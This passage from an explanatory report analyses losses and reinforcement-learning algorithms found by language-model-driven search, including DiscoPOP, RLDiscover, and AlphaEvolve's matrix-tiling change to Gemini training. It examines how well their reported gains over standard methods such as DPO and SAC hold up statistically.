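|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 | −0.731 | −0.731 |
| −0.119 | −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 | −0.530 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 | −0.500 | +0.784 |
| 0.072 | 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 | −0.482 | 0 |
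| 0.25 | 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 | −0.438 | −0.750 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 | −0.269 | −0.368 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.049 | 0.050 | −0.047 | −0.050 |

DPO's loss falls steadily as x increases. DiscoPOP's loss falls to a local minimum at x = −0.119, rises to a local maximum at x = 0.072, and then keeps falling. Training starts between these two points, where the slope has the wrong sign.

The loss climbs at x = 0 because it is switching from the logistic curve, which has a value of 0.693 there, to the exponential curve, which has a value of 1. As x rises, weight shifts to the exponential curve at a rate of 0.25/0.05 = 5 per unit of x, which adds 5 × 0.307 = 1.534 to the slope. Both curves are falling, and at half weight each they contribute −0.25 and −0.5, so the total slope is +0.784.

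DiscoPOP's loss would have no hump if GPT-4 had written the weight as σ(βρ), in line with the rest of its formula. The weight would then change more slowly, by only 0.25 per unit of x, and the loss's slope at zero would be −0.67. The hump therefore exists because one factor of β is missing from the code. GPT-4 may have left it out on purpose, but Lu and colleagues treat such omissions as something future searches should prevent.

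At the first step, the loss has the same slope for every pair, so DiscoPOP's gradient is exactly DPO's multiplied by −1.57. These runs use the AdamW optimizer, whose updates depend little on the overall size of the gradient. The first step with DiscoPOP is therefore almost exactly DPO's first step in reverse, and it makes the model favour the preferred answers less than the reference model does.

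Lu and colleagues describe this differently, writing that the loss surprisingly has "negative gradients at the starting point". A negative slope would not be surprising, since DPO, SLiC and IPO all have one, so they may have meant the direction in which training moves the margin, which is negative. They suggest that this could help by adding randomness or by creating a curriculum, in which the model learns some examples before others, but they did not test either idea.

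A single pair trained alone in small steps would slide into the local minimum and stay there. In real training, many pairs share parameters, so an update for one pair changes the margins of others. Once a pair's margin rises above ρ = 1.44 or falls below −2.37, its updates push upwards. These distances are small. In a 300-token answer, a margin of 1.44 requires a change of only about 0.5% in the probability of each token. In a test on film reviews, 92% of the training pairs ended up to the right of the hump.

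The two losses are more alike away from zero. At large x, both curves are close to e^(−x) and both slopes approach zero, although Lu and colleagues say that the exponential part emphasizes large positive margins more strongly. The difference is greatest at small and moderate positive margins, where DiscoPOP's slope is 1 + e^(−x) times DPO's once the switch is complete, or about 1.6 times as steep at x = 0.5 and 1.05 times at x = 3.

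### Does the hump help?

The search also tested some losses similar to DiscoPOP. One proposal in the published log has the same formula with the hinge curve in place of the exponential. The two curves have the same value and slope at x = 0, so this loss has practically the same hump. GPT-4 proposed it as a way to use the logistic loss early in training and the hinge loss later. Two of the seven selected losses, AQL and CELL, blend the same curves without a hump.

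| Loss | Logistic curve blended with | Weight on the second curve | Slope at x = 0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal in the log | hinge | σ(ρ) | +0.78 | 7.669 |
| AQL | hinge | about σ(βρ) | −0.67 | 7.953 |
| DiscoPOP | exponential | σ(ρ) | +0.78 | 7.916 |
| CELL | exponential | always one half | −0.75 | 7.925 |

For each second curve, the version without the hump scored higher, though only slightly for the exponential, so these scores are no evidence that the hump helps. DiscoPOP clearly beat CELL on a held-out dialogue test, but CELL also has a much larger gradient on pairs with negative margins, so the hump may not explain that result.

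Lu and colleagues propose that the hump may help catch noisy pairs, where the rater's choice was close to arbitrary. They tested this on the film reviews, using a separate classifier's scores for how positive each text was. In the 1.35% of pairs that lay between the local minimum and maximum, the two texts' scores differed by 0.98 points on average, compared with 3.86 across all pairs.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper gives an average difference of 4.09 for pairs to the left of the minimum and 1.14 for pairs to the right of the maximum. These numbers cannot be right because, with the group sizes, they imply an overall average of 1.32. If the two are swapped, the overall average is exactly 3.86. Pairs to the left of the minimum then also differ by only 1.14 points on average, although nothing has trapped them there. Any loss would tend to leave nearly equal answers with low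 margins because they are hard to tell apart.

The hump may reduce ranking accuracy. Lu and colleagues plot training statistics for four losses (DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP). DiscoPOP was the least accurate of these at ranking the answers in the evaluation pairs, although the same model did well on MT-Bench. The lower accuracy would be expected if some pairs stayed on the wrong side of the hump.

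### Why it fails at some values of β

The film-review test used the rewritten formula with nine values of β from 0.01 to 5. Training failed at 0.01, 2.5 and 5. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the search used only 0.05.

The failure at β = 0.01 is consistent with the shape of the loss. The hump always sits at the same x, but the margin ρ is x divided by β, so a smaller β makes the hump wider in ρ. At β = 0.01, the local minimum is at ρ = −11.9 and the local maximum is at ρ = 7.2. Getting over the hump therefore requires a margin five times as large as at β = 0.05. For a 60-token review, that is a change of about 13% in the probability of each token. The model in this run wrote mostly negative reviews, although the training data favoured positive ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the local minimum.

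At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, and the model then produced invalid numbers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the slope around the hump was too steep and that gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, might help. But raising β steepens DPO's slope in the same proportion, and DiscoPOP's slope at zero is only 1.57 times DPO's.

Another possible cause is how the computer evaluates the formula. For a very negative x, e^(−x) is enormous, but its weight is so close to zero that their exact product is negligible. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, e^(−x) overflows to infinity when x falls below about −88, while the weight rounds to zero, and infinity times zero gives an invalid number. This would take a margin of about −1,770 at β = 0.05, but only −36 at β = 2.5 and −18 at β = 5. If this is what happened, rewriting the code to avoid computing the huge exponential would fix the problem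 without changing the loss.

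## Is DiscoPOP better than the losses people wrote?

DiscoPOP is about as good as DPO, and the published results are too noisy to show that it is better. Lu and colleagues reported small gains on chat benchmarks and none on summarization. They also tested two models trained with DPO, and on most of the chat measures the gap between those two was about as large as the gap between DiscoPOP and DPO, or larger.

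### The results from 2024

The search used scores from MT-Bench. The main held-out test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo chooses between a model's answer and GPT-4's answer to each of several hundred instructions. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also calculates a length-controlled win rate. For another test, Lu and colleagues trained new models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare 694 of the models' summaries with ones that people had preferred.

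The table includes two DPO models made with the same recipe. Lu and colleagues trained one, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had already trained and published the other.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Summaries, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | not tested |
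| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 ± 1.00 | 13.58 ± 0.67 | 85.34 ± 1.18 |
| DBAQL (found) | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| AQL (found) | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
| PADLL (found) | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL (found) | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
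| CELL (found) | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| DiscoPOP (found) | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL (found) | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's win rate is 2 points higher than that of the DPO model Lu and colleagues trained, which is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. DiscoPOP leads the official model by 1.2 points, or by 0.05 after the length correction. On summaries, it scored slightly below DPO.

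The film-review test used GPT-2, a small older model. Lu and colleagues plotted how positive the model's reviews were against its distance from the reference model. A good loss makes the reviews positive while keeping the model close to the reference. At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the model trained with DiscoPOP wrote more positive reviews than the one trained with DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. At larger values of β, its reviews generally still scored higher. This is DiscoPOP's best result against DPO, but it excludes the three values of β at which DiscoPOP's training failed.

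### Luck in picking the best of 100

Suppose 100 candidate losses are equally good, and luck alone spreads their scores along a bell curve. The highest score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A search would return that loss as a discovery, but the expected score of a new model trained with it would be the mean.

Converting this into MT-Bench points requires an estimate of how much the score varies between models trained with the same loss. The two DPO models differ by 0.078. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.07. If 100 candidates were all exactly as good as DPO, the best of them would then score about 8.02, which is higher than the 7.978 scored by the actual best, DBAQL.

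The published log includes a model that is nearly a third DPO run. It was trained with GPT-4's first proposal, whose safety margin of only 0.1 changes DPO's slope at the start of training by a quarter of one percent. Yet it scored 7.709, which is 0.178 below DPO. The three scores have a mean of 7.80 and a standard deviation of 0.09. With that mean and spread, the best of just 25 candidates would reach DBAQL's score by luck, and about one DPO run in ten would match DiscoPOP's.

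This estimate is rough because it rests on only three scores, and the true standard deviation could be half as large or several times larger. Differences in software or hardware may explain part of the gap between the two DPO models. The 100 candidates also varied widely in quality. One in the log scored only 6.425, and a candidate that bad had almost no chance of getting the top score by luck. But 5 of the log's 14 scored candidates reached 7.84 or more. If the other runs were similar, about 35 of the 100 were in DPO's range, which is more than the 25 needed for luck to explain the best score.

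Repeating the training with each loss would have made the comparisons more conclusive. If the standard deviation is 0.09, confirming DBAQL's lead over DPO at two standard errors would take about eight training runs with each loss. Confirming DiscoPOP's lead on MT-Bench, which is only 0.03, would take about 80.

### What the held-out tests can show

The seven losses selected by the search did not generally beat DPO on new tests. On AlpacaEval, their win rates averaged 11.59%, while those of the two DPO models averaged 11.61%. On summarization, six of the seven scored below DPO. DBAQL, the winner of the search, did worse than both DPO models on AlpacaEval. Selecting losses by their MT-Bench scores therefore did not reliably find ones that do well on other tests.

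Some of the seven may still be better than DPO. Their AlpacaEval win rates run from 8% to 14%, too wide a range for the choice of test questions to explain. The differences could come from the losses or from luck in training, and there is evidence that luck in training has a large effect. Lu and colleagues also compared each model with the model it started from, before any preference training. DiscoPOP won 65.18 ± 0.32% of these comparisons after the length correction, and DPO won 63.34 ± 0.30%. According to Lu and colleagues, this is the only measure on which DiscoPOP's lead over the other top losses is significant. But the official DPO model, trained with the same loss as their DPO model, won only 59.88 ± 0.41%, which is 3.5 points lower, or almost seven standard errors. The reported standard errors don't include luck in training, so they make DiscoPOP's 1.8-point lead look much firmer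 than it is.

The AlpacaEval test also seems to have used the same models as the search, so a model that benefited from a lucky training run would keep its advantage on the new questions. The summary and film-review tests are stricter in this respect because they required new training runs.

The held-out tests are weaker evidence still because Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on them. If seven losses were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.35 standard deviations above their mean. On AlpacaEval, that is about 1.4 points from random variation in the questions alone. DiscoPOP ranked third of the seven there, so chance probably raised its score by less, but only a new test run after the choice could show how much of its lead remains.

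Lu and colleagues base their case on results across several tasks and losses. DiscoPOP did well or competitively on three held-out tasks, which used different data and, for the film reviews, a different model. Three of the discovered losses (DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL) beat the human-written ones on AlpacaEval, so the result does not depend on a single lucky candidate. PADLL also matched DPO's win rate on summaries, but it fell well behind after the length correction, at 76% against 83%. These results are reasonable evidence that GPT-4 can write losses that compete with DPO, which was far from obvious in 2024. They are weaker evidence that any of these losses is better than DPO, because the other four discovered losses passed the same search and did no better than DPO on AlpacaEval.

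### Do other new losses beat DPO?

DiscoPOP is easy to try because the open-source training library TRL lists it among the available losses in a settings file, *dpo config*. The listing doesn't show how many people use DiscoPOP or whether it works better for them.

Two larger comparisons of preference losses test many similar changes to the loss, but not DiscoPOP itself. One of them, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski et al., 2025), compared eight losses, including DPO and IPO. It tuned each loss separately, with at least six values of β and four learning rates, whereas the DiscoPOP search used a single β throughout. After tuning, every alternative did about as well as DPO or worse.

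The main difference Gorbatovski and colleagues found was that losses that compare the two answers in a pair did better than losses that separately push the preferred answer up and the other one down. DPO and DiscoPOP are both in the first group because they depend only on the margin between the answers, so this finding gives no reason to expect a large gap between them.

Li (*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with DPO and with each of 19 alternatives, using five random seeds per method. With 19 comparisons, at least one would probably look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, so Li divided the threshold by 19. By this standard, no alternative beat DPO, and one was significantly worse. That was SimPO, which drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, and it scored 11.5 percentage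 points lower than DPO.

The study's summary overstates the evidence that losses don't matter. The best alternative scored 4.1 points above DPO and still fell short of the strict threshold, so the test could easily have missed a useful gain. Li also found a bug that had made training runs with different seeds identical. In the runs repeated after the fix, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, several times the spread between seeds, which is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the loss is worth about one point.

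Rankings also changed with model size. SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion among the five methods that Li tested at both sizes. The search that found DiscoPOP used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so even a real advantage at that size might not hold at others.

Some researchers still report clear gains over DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) presents a loss that beat DPO, SimPO and a third method on AlpacaEval with two models. The loss not only changes the formula but also uses extra information, the reference model's most likely answer. The researchers chose its settings with a grid search ranked by AlpacaEval score, so the problem of picking the best of many applies here too. On one of the models, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 41% to 46% across three penalties, even after each was tuned.

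### Learning a loss on a simulated robot

If noise is the obstacle, one remedy is to search on a task that takes so little compute that every test can be repeated many times. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* does this, but its losses are neural networks instead of code written by a language model.

DPO's margin contains logarithms because the penalty for moving away from the reference model is a KL divergence. If another measure of distance replaces it, another increasing function, here called h, takes the logarithm's place. (The measures of distance come from functions known as mirror maps, which give the method its name, mirror preference optimization.) The training objective is then to maximize

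g( β · [h(π(w)) − h(π_ref(w)) − h(π(l)) + h(π_ref(l))] )

With h = log, the part in square brackets is the margin ρ. DiscoPOP changes only the outer curve, g, while this search can also change h. A second version drops the reference model and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answers. The functions are represented by small networks built so that their output can only rise with their input.

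The outer loop makes 128 random changes to the networks' parameters and applies each one in both directions, giving 256 losses. It trains a simulated robot with each loss and moves the parameters towards the changes that helped. The robot, a four-legged "ant", can already walk and must learn from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks to do so without using one leg. The simulator computes the true reward, so no language model has to judge the result, and the researchers could train 25 robots for every figure they report.

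The learned losses clearly outperformed the human-written ones on this task. The best human-written loss reached a reward of 3,683 ± 78, and the best learned one reached 3,931 ± 69. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels, the best human-written method, plain imitation of the preferred walks, fell to 2,049 ± 33, while a learned loss still reached 3,417 ± 82.

These losses did not carry over to language models. When the researchers fixed g to DPO's logistic curve, the search rediscovered DPO in one version and a known loss called CPO in the other. The rediscovered CPO loss also performed like CPO on language models. The losses with a learned g did poorly, and the researchers suspect they had become too specialized. The recorded walks cover most of what the robot can do, while preference pairs cover very little of what a chatbot can write. The networks had also received only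 a narrow range of inputs and behaved irregularly outside it.

A lesson that people drew from the results did transfer. The learned losses kept pushing after the model favoured the preferred example, whereas most human-written losses ease off at that point. The researchers built a new loss by hand around this idea. It begins with imitation and gradually shifts its weight to SimPO's preference loss. In three tests on language models, its best version had the highest AlpacaEval win rate each time. It scored 35.4% against DPO's 30.7% in one test and 41.6% against 32.8% in another. After the length correction, it trailed DPO by 1.9 points in the first and led by 1.1 in the second, so longer answers account for much of the gain.

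The researchers tried three schedules for the shift from imitation to preferences. On the robot, the schedule that switched late and abruptly came last on all four datasets in the main comparison, and a gradual, accelerating one came first. On language models the order was reversed in all three tests, so choosing a schedule by its robot results would have meant picking the worst one for a chatbot.

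## Can the search find whole reinforcement-learning algorithms?

Language models have written complete reinforcement-learning algorithms that teach simulated machines to land, climb and run. These algorithms have rarely beaten the best standard ones. When a search instead improves an existing algorithm, the gain depends heavily on how good that algorithm originally was.

### What the update rule has to do

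In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. An agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A network called the policy chooses the actions, and training aims to raise the return, which is the total reward over one attempt at the task. The update rule must assign credit to the actions that led to a reward, even though the reward may arrive hundreds of steps later.

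Most algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come. The critic can learn from its own later estimates, a technique known as bootstrapping. Suppose it expects 10 from the current state, the agent then receives a reward of 1, and the critic expects 12 from the next state. The new target for the first estimate is 13, so that estimate was 3 too low. (Most algorithms also discount later rewards slightly.)

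Researchers usually measure new algorithms against these three:

- DQN estimates the return of every available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. It works only where the agent chooses from a short list of actions.
- PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. It typically stops pushing once the action's probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value or fallen below 0.8 times.
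- SAC handles continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. It reuses old experience, rewards some randomness, and trains two critics, taking the lower of their estimates to guard against optimism.

### A search that forbids the standard mechanisms

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to push language models away from these designs with prompts that forbade critics, bootstrapping and PPO's way of adjusting action probabilities. The search had no human-written seed program, so the language model wrote the first candidates from a description of the problem. The policy network and the optimizer stayed fixed.

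The system made later candidates by rewriting one major mechanism of a parent (65% of the time) or combining two parents (35%). It chose the second parent partly for its score and partly for how much its code differed from the first parent's. Weighting score and code difference equally worked better than using either alone.

Each candidate went through 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. Its fitness was the average return across the tasks, rescaled to between 0 and 1. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a search of ten generations used about 1,200 GPU-hours. The two searches with GPT-5.2 reached a final fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, and the two with Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.37 to 0.47. The researchers analysed only the best algorithm from each GPT-5.2 search.

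Both algorithms learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The one named CG-FPD works like this:

1. A network learns to predict how each action will change the situation, what reward will follow, and whether the attempt will end.
2. The algorithm samples many short sequences of actions, close to what the policy would do, and plays them out in this learned model.
3. It scores each sequence by predicted reward and survival, with a penalty for inconsistent predictions.
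4. It samples again around the best sequences, a few times over.
5. It averages the first actions of the final sequences, giving more weight to higher scores, and trains the policy to produce that average.

Once trained, the policy acts without planning. The other algorithm, DF-CWP-CP, computes how the predicted outcome would change with the policy's parameters and adjusts them directly, instead of sampling sequences. It gives less weight to steps where the learned model's predictions are uncertain, so the policy gains little from exploiting the model's mistakes. The algorithm also favours actions that strongly affect the predicted outcome. This gives it something to learn from on tasks such as MountainCar, where the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top of a hill.

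The fourth step of CG-FPD is the cross-entropy method, a standard planning technique that the opening prompt had banned by name. That prompt also banned imitation learning, and the fifth step can fairly be described as imitation learning. The prompts for later edits did not repeat either ban. Sygkounas and colleagues describe what they found as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new kinds of update.

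Adding a critic's estimate, one of the forbidden ingredients, to CG-FPD's planner lowered peak performance on the three tasks reported (from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, for instance), although results varied less between seeds. The rest of the algorithm had evolved without a critic, so this is weak evidence about whether critics are useful in general.

The table compares both algorithms with the best of PPO, DQN, SAC and A2C (an older algorithm related to PPO). Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

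| Task | In the search? | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | yes | 500 (three tied) | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | yes | 250 ± 4 (DQN) | 241 ± 11 | 261 ± 19 |
| MountainCar | yes | −128 ± 45 (PPO) | −106 ± 11 | −109 ± 7 |
| Acrobot | yes | −61.9 ± 0.1 (DQN) | −90.6 ± 5.9 | −78.7 ± 8.7 |
| HalfCheetah | yes | 4,989 ± 2,668 (SAC) | 2,408 ± 312 | 2,104 ± 247 |
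| Reacher | no | −2.05 ± 0.19 (SAC) | −2.67 ± 0.15 | −5.43 ± 0.44 |
| Swimmer | no | 95 ± 29 (PPO) | 248 ± 36 | 220 ± 32 |
| Inverted Pendulum | no | 1,000 (three tied) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | no | 4,595 ± 252 (SAC) | 1,604 ± 147 | 1,298 ± 63 |
| Pusher | no | −25.5 ± 0.3 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 ± 0.9 | −39.9 ± 0.9 |

A standard algorithm wins on five tasks, and two are ties. The new algorithms lead clearly on Swimmer and more modestly on MountainCar, but their lead on LunarLander is within the noise. That is a respectable result for algorithms written without a seed program, but the comparison is biased in their favour. After the search, a language model proposed a range for each constant in the new algorithms. The researchers sampled settings from these ranges and reported the best result for each task, including the five that the search had not used. They don't report tuning the standard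 algorithms this way.

The scores also come from the best point in each training run, not the end. This applies to every algorithm, but it favors those that peak and then get worse, as both new ones often did.

### Editing an algorithm that already works

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) starts from working versions of SAC, PPO and DQN. A candidate can change five functions, which compute the state encoding, the critic's target, the critic's loss, the policy's loss and an exploration bonus. The surrounding training code stays fixed.

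At first, each edit changes only one of the five. The system picks the function with the highest value of

average gain + c · √(ln t / n)

where n is the number of batches of edits it has already spent on that function and t is the total for all five. The second term is large for a neglected function, so the search returns to it from time to time. Because c shrinks as the search goes on, the average gain matters more and more. When the gains dry up, the system merges the best versions one by one, keeping each only if the score does not fall. The language model may then edit all five functions together.

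Candidates pass through three levels of testing. The figures are averages per search over six locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body learns to walk or run.

| Steps of experience | Seeds | Candidates tested | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 230 | 37 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 1 million | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The total is 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 to test all 230 candidates at the top level. Rankings from the first level had a correlation of 0.73 with the final rankings, and those from the second had 0.80, so the short runs seemed to predict the long ones fairly well. But both figures pool several tasks, and Li and colleagues caution that much of the first correlation reflects differences between tasks, not between candidates for the same task.

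It is unclear whether the two-stage editing helps. On four SAC tasks, the full system averaged 0.784 and the version without the first stage averaged 0.758, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best expected score. That gap is smaller than the spread between repeated searches on some of the tasks. For PPO, giving every candidate a full test did better than the full system on both tasks, even though it allowed only 43 candidates.

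### How much depends on the seed program

The final programs beat their seed programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. However, Li and colleagues wrote the seed programs themselves, and some were weak. On nine SAC tasks, they repeated the search starting from well-known open-source implementations with the same network size and settings.

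| Task | Own SAC | After search | Open-source SAC | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheetah-run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| walker-walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
| walker-run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |
| quadruped-walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |
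| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| **Median gain** | | **20.1%** | | **2.6%** |

On HalfCheetah, the search improved the researchers' own SAC by 78%, but the result was still 18% below the open-source program before any search. The result was also 7 to 22% below that program on cheetah-run, walker-run and Ant. On these four tasks, switching to the open-source program would have helped more than the search did.

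The open-source HalfCheetah score is also more than twice the 4,989 that Sygkounas and colleagues report for SAC, so their new algorithms are probably further behind a well-implemented SAC than in their comparison.

Six of the nine gains over open-source seeds are smaller than the combined spread between training seeds, and only the gain on walker-run is clearly larger than two standard errors. All nine gains are positive, which looks like stronger evidence, but the way Li and colleagues chose the winners may have contributed to this. They picked each winner from five finalists by its average over training seeds 0, 42 and 123, and the published scores use the same three seeds.

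If the five finalists and the seed program were all equally good, the best finalist would beat the seed program five times in six, and would do so on all nine tasks about one time in five. With entirely fresh training runs, the chance of winning all nine by luck would be only one in 512. The actual probability is somewhere in between, because the researchers retrained many of the winners before reporting them. On the nine PPO and DQN tasks, seven winners scored lower when retrained, so repeating a random seed does not reproduce a run exactly, and retraining added some new randomness. Only MountainCar had additional random seeds. The list of retrained SAC winners omits Ant, which has the largest gain over an open-source seed program.

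The largest gains were on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. On one task, pushing an object to a target, the average return rose from 5 to 1,825, a 363-fold increase. That average comes from three seeds, with returns of 240, 4,459 and 776. On a pick-and-place task, one seed reached 2,887 and the other two stayed below 4.

These programs also contain a lot of task-specific engineering. All five Meta-World winners turn the raw observations into features such as the distance from the hand to the object, and give the agent extra reward for progress. Someone who knows the task could add the same features and rewards to ordinary SAC, so these gains are poor evidence of a better general algorithm.

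### The same change, again and again

One change turned up in 16 of the 17 SAC winners, all five PPO winners and three of the four DQN winners. They replace the critic's squared error with a robust loss, which limits the influence of large errors. The best-known example is the Huber loss. For an error e and a threshold δ, it is

e²/2 if |e| ≤ δ, and δ · (|e| − δ/2) otherwise

The slope of the Huber loss grows with the error up to δ and then stays constant. With squared error, the slope at an error of 10 is ten times the slope at an error of 1, but with the Huber loss and δ = 1, the two slopes are equal. Limiting the effect of large errors makes sense for a critic that learns from its own estimates, because a large error early in training may mean that the target is wrong. Nine of the SAC winners also adjust the threshold δ during training. The walker-walk program sets it to a running average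 of the 90th percentile of recent errors, which limits the influence of roughly the largest tenth.

The recurrence is weaker evidence than it appears. The searches were separate, but they shared a method and started from squared error, and the Huber loss is a textbook remedy that any capable language model can produce. Li and colleagues note that DQN already used it in 2015, so their search on DQN partly restored a component missing from the seed program. They did not test the effect of adding only the Huber loss to the seed program.

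Another common change appears to be adapted to the task. Standard SAC always uses the lower of its two critics' estimates, but 12 of the 17 winners blend the lower estimate with the average and shift the balance during training. The locomotion programs generally shift weight from the average to the lower estimate, while the programs for driving and for the robot arm usually do the reverse.

The winners also contain mistakes and unused code. PPO normally encourages some randomness in the agent's actions, but the PPO winner on Hopper has a reversed sign, so it penalizes randomness. This program still beat its seed program by 84%. In three of the four DQN winners, the language model's comments describe code that never runs as the main improvement.

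### Do the programs work on other tasks?

Li and colleagues took four SAC programs, each evolved on one locomotion task, and trained agents with them on the eight other tasks. They counted how often a program beat their own SAC implementation. The last column gives the same count against the open-source scores.

| Program evolved on | Beats the researchers' own SAC | Beats open-source SAC |
|---|---|---|
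| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| walker-walk | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Walker2d (an earlier version) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

On new tasks, the programs usually perform better than a mediocre SAC but worse than a good one.

Li and colleagues attribute the Walker2d program's poor results to changes that occur after a fixed number of steps instead of a fraction of the training run. That cannot be the reason in this test, because every run lasted one million steps, so the changes would occur at the same point either way. They also mention constants that suit only one task's rewards, which are a more plausible cause.

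On five of the nine tasks, a program evolved for another task scored higher than the one evolved for that task from the same kind of seed. On Ant, the program evolved for walker-walk scored about 5,650, while the one evolved for Ant scored 3,786. A search on a single task evidently misses improvements it could have found, so scoring candidates on several tasks at once, as Sygkounas and colleagues did, may find better algorithms.

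### Other ways to find an algorithm

Goldie and colleagues compared language-model proposals with neural update rules, the type used in DiscoRL, and with two kinds of copies made from such rules after training. One kind is another neural network, and the other is a formula that a separate search fits to the original rule's outputs.

The language model did best when the rule had few inputs. In one test, the optimizer could use eight numbers: the parameter, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. The language model's optimizers performed best both on the tasks used in the search and on new ones. One of them adds the gradient to a 70:30 mix of two averages, then multiplies the result by 1.05 if the gradient and the mix have the same sign and by 0.95 if they don't. Part of the advantage came from using a learning rate tuned for the seed program on every task, including the new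 ones. The neural rules had no equivalent tuning.

The formulas usually did worse than the language model, and sometimes produced invalid numbers on new tasks. Copying a rule into a second network of the same size often helped slightly on new tasks and needed no further experience from the environment.

The PPO-like component that did best on new tasks limits how far an action's probability can move. With the usual settings, PPO stops pushing a good action's probability up at 1.2 times its old value and a bad action's down at 0.8 times. The language model wrote two versions of the component, and each stops the push in only one direction. The version evolved on a simulated robot stops pushing bad actions down at about 0.6 times, but for good actions it only weakens the push, by at most 60%. The version evolved on small video games stops pushing good actions up at 1.19 times and places no limit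 on bad ones.

Goldie and colleagues recommend language-model proposals when the inputs are few and easy to understand, a good seed program exists, and the settings can be tuned on each new task. They recommend neural networks for rules with many inputs. The search by Sygkounas and colleagues suggests that a seed program is not always necessary. It produced working algorithms from a description alone, using a newer model than Goldie and colleagues' o3-mini and hundreds of candidates instead of tens. However, those algorithms scored below SAC, which dates from 2018, on every continuous-control task except Swimmer and the easily solved Inverted Pendulum.

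## What did AlphaEvolve change in the training of Gemini?

AlphaEvolve changed how Gemini's training code divides some of its matrix multiplications, and Google reports that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The loss, the update rule and the network stayed the same, so the change is much narrower than a new learning algorithm.

### Cutting a multiplication into blocks

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, a chip used to train neural networks. The kernel in question multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) on TPUs, Google's accelerators.

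Suppose both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. Their product has about 17 million entries, and each one combines a full row of the first matrix with a full column of the second. If the chip fetched that row and column from its main memory for every entry, it would fetch about 137 billion numbers, and its arithmetic units would sit idle most of the time.

Tiling avoids most of these fetches. The chip works on one block of the result at a time and keeps the numbers it needs in a small, fast memory. For a block of 128 × 128 entries, it fetches 128 rows and 128 columns and uses each number 128 times. This reduces the total to about 1.1 billion fetches, and blocks of 512 × 512 reduce it to about 270 million.

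Bigger blocks can be worse because they take up more of the fast memory, which other operations may need, and can waste work at the edges of a matrix. If a matrix has 1,100 rows, blocks of 512 rows must cover 1,536, and 28% of the work goes into padding. Blocks of 128 rows cover 1,152 and waste less than 5%. The best choice also depends on which shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles most efficiently, on any extra operations built into the kernel, and on how the compiler translates the code for the chip.

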